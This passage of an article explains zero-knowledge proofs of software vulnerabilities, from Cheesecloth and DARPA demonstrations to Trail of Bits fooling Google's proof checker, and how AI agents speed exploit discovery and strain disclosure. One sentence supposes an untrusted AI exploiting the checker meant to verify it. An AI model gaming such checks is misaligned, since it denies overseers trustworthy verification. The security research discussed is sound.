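A zero-knowledge proof can establish more before the fix. It lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. Here, as in a rerun, the statement is that some input x makes the program break a rule, and the prover shows that it knows such an x. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains that if the proof system is sound, a cheating prover can't produce a valid proof of a false statement.

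Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, describe a tool that produces such proofs for programs in C, C++ and Rust. It works in four steps:

1. The tool translates the public program into instructions for a very simple imaginary computer.
2. It turns the rules of that computer into a large network of additions and multiplications. The network checks that each step of a run follows correctly from the one before, and that the run breaks a rule such as writing outside a buffer.
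3. The prover runs the program on the secret input and feeds the record of that run into the network.
4. The prover and the verifier exchange messages until the verifier is convinced that the network accepted the record.

For the toy program, the verifier would learn that some file makes `parse_record` write outside its buffer within a certain number of steps, but not that the length byte is 32 or which line is at fault. Such a proof is useful only if the flaw is hard to find, and anyone could find this one by reading ten lines of code.

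DARPA funded this work through its SIEVE programme and announced the first demonstrations in *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021). A team led by the company Galois took about eight minutes to prove that a known memory error existed in GRIT, which converts images for the Game Boy Advance. Trail of Bits worked on the MSP430, a small processor used in embedded devices, and proved that an undisclosed attack could open a smart lock. Its proof statements ranged from 86 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes, and a desktop computer took 23 to 256 seconds to verify them.

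Cuéllar and colleagues then covered larger programs, using a machine with 128 processor cores. Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* gives faster times for March 2024:

| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Data exchanged | Time in the 2023 paper | Time in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Write outside a buffer | 5,000 | 845 MB | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s |
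| FFmpeg | Write outside a buffer | 79,000 | 19 GB | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL | Heartbleed, a leak of private data | 1.3 million | 460 GB | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min |

An ordinary processor can execute 1.3 million simple instructions in about a millisecond, so even the faster OpenSSL proof takes millions of times as long as a rerun. All three flaws were already public, and the researchers had to divide the program into parts by hand for the FFmpeg proof. The finder would have to repeat the exchange for each new verifier, because the verifier has to take part in it.

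Heartbleed doesn't break a memory rule in the way the other two do, so the researchers had to mark in OpenSSL's code where passwords enter and where data leaves for the network. The verifier can read these marks and decide whether they describe a real leak. As with web flaws, a person has to approve the rule before the proof means anything.

DARPA described the demonstrations as proving "exploitability". That description is fair for the smart lock, since the proof concerned the result of an attack. The GRIT proof established only a memory error, which an attacker may or may not be able to use.

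### When the secret input attacks the checker

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) demonstrated that a zero-knowledge proof depends on the program that checks the secret input. Google had designed a circuit, a sequence of operations for a quantum computer, that could help break widely used encryption. It kept the circuit secret and published a proof of how few operations the circuit needed. The proof came from a program that simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations.

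Trail of Bits found errors in the counting program and wrote a circuit that exploited them. Google's original verification code accepted a false proof that the circuit used none of the most resource-intensive type of operation, although it used 5,980,691. The errors, which Google has since corrected, do not affect its scientific claims.

The cryptography had worked, in the sense that the program did produce that count. A proof of a vulnerability could fail in the same way if the secret input exploits the checker instead of the supposedly faulty program. In an ordinary rerun, a developer can trace the input through the code and notice the trick. The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof can't, because the proof is designed to hide the input. This is a particular concern with an untrusted AI, since a system that is good at finding flaws in software may also find them in the checker.

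The maintainer still needs the input itself, or at least a good description of the flaw, to write a fix. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for convincing others, such as a company that has ignored a report or a buyer who wants evidence before paying a reward.

### How long a secret lasts

Both methods assume that a flaw stays secret if nobody publishes the details. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, argued in August 2026 that this assumption is no longer safe. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's website began receiving suspicious requests about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that his own AI agents could find the exploit when they knew only roughly what the flaw was about.

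The suspicious requests are the weaker evidence. They used a standard method of reaching files outside the intended folder, which older scanning tools also use, so only their timing suggests a connection with the patch. The experiment with his own agents supports his argument more directly, although as an expert on OCaml he may be better than most attackers at directing such a search.

If he is right, a zero-knowledge proof reveals more than it seems to, because it discloses the program, the type of flaw and the maximum number of steps needed to reach it, which together make a good hint. An entry in Anthropic's ledger reveals much less, because the project's name stays hidden until the disclosure period ends.

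Developers on an open-source security mailing list had already discussed this in the spring. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed out that several groups using language models had reported the same flaw while the first report was still secret. He recommended handling AI-found flaws in public if secrecy would delay the patch. Tarreau (2026) wrote in the same discussion that he increasingly did so. According to a passage in Tarreau's message, Stanley (2026) was tempted to do the same. He also noted that public AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that others can easily repeat a discovery amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. He still planned to keep reminding his colleagues to avoid unnecessary secrecy.

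The value of secrecy depends on how quickly somebody else would find the flaw. If outsiders would find it once every 60 days on average, at random times, the chance that it remains undiscovered for t days is

e^(−t/60).

The chance that the vulnerability stays undiscovered by outsiders is 61% for a 30-day deadline and 22% for a 90-day one. If a public hint reduces the average time to discovery to two days, the chance of it staying undiscovered for a week is 3%. The cost of an AI search matters most when outsiders have to search a whole program without a hint, and much less once they know where to look.

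Actual attacks are harder to trace to AI. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws from the PHP2Shell project, whose researchers had used AI. Syed and Khan report that before the flaws became public, Amazon's cloud division saw attempts to exploit them but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. There is no evidence that the attackers used AI.

InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's answer as patching and releasing faster. Other parts of the process may not keep up. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-transfer tool rclone, received over 40 security reports in one month, compared with about 20 in the project's first ten years. Willison quotes him saying that getting a CVE number used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so he publishes the fixes first, with "CVE-PENDING" in place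 of the number.
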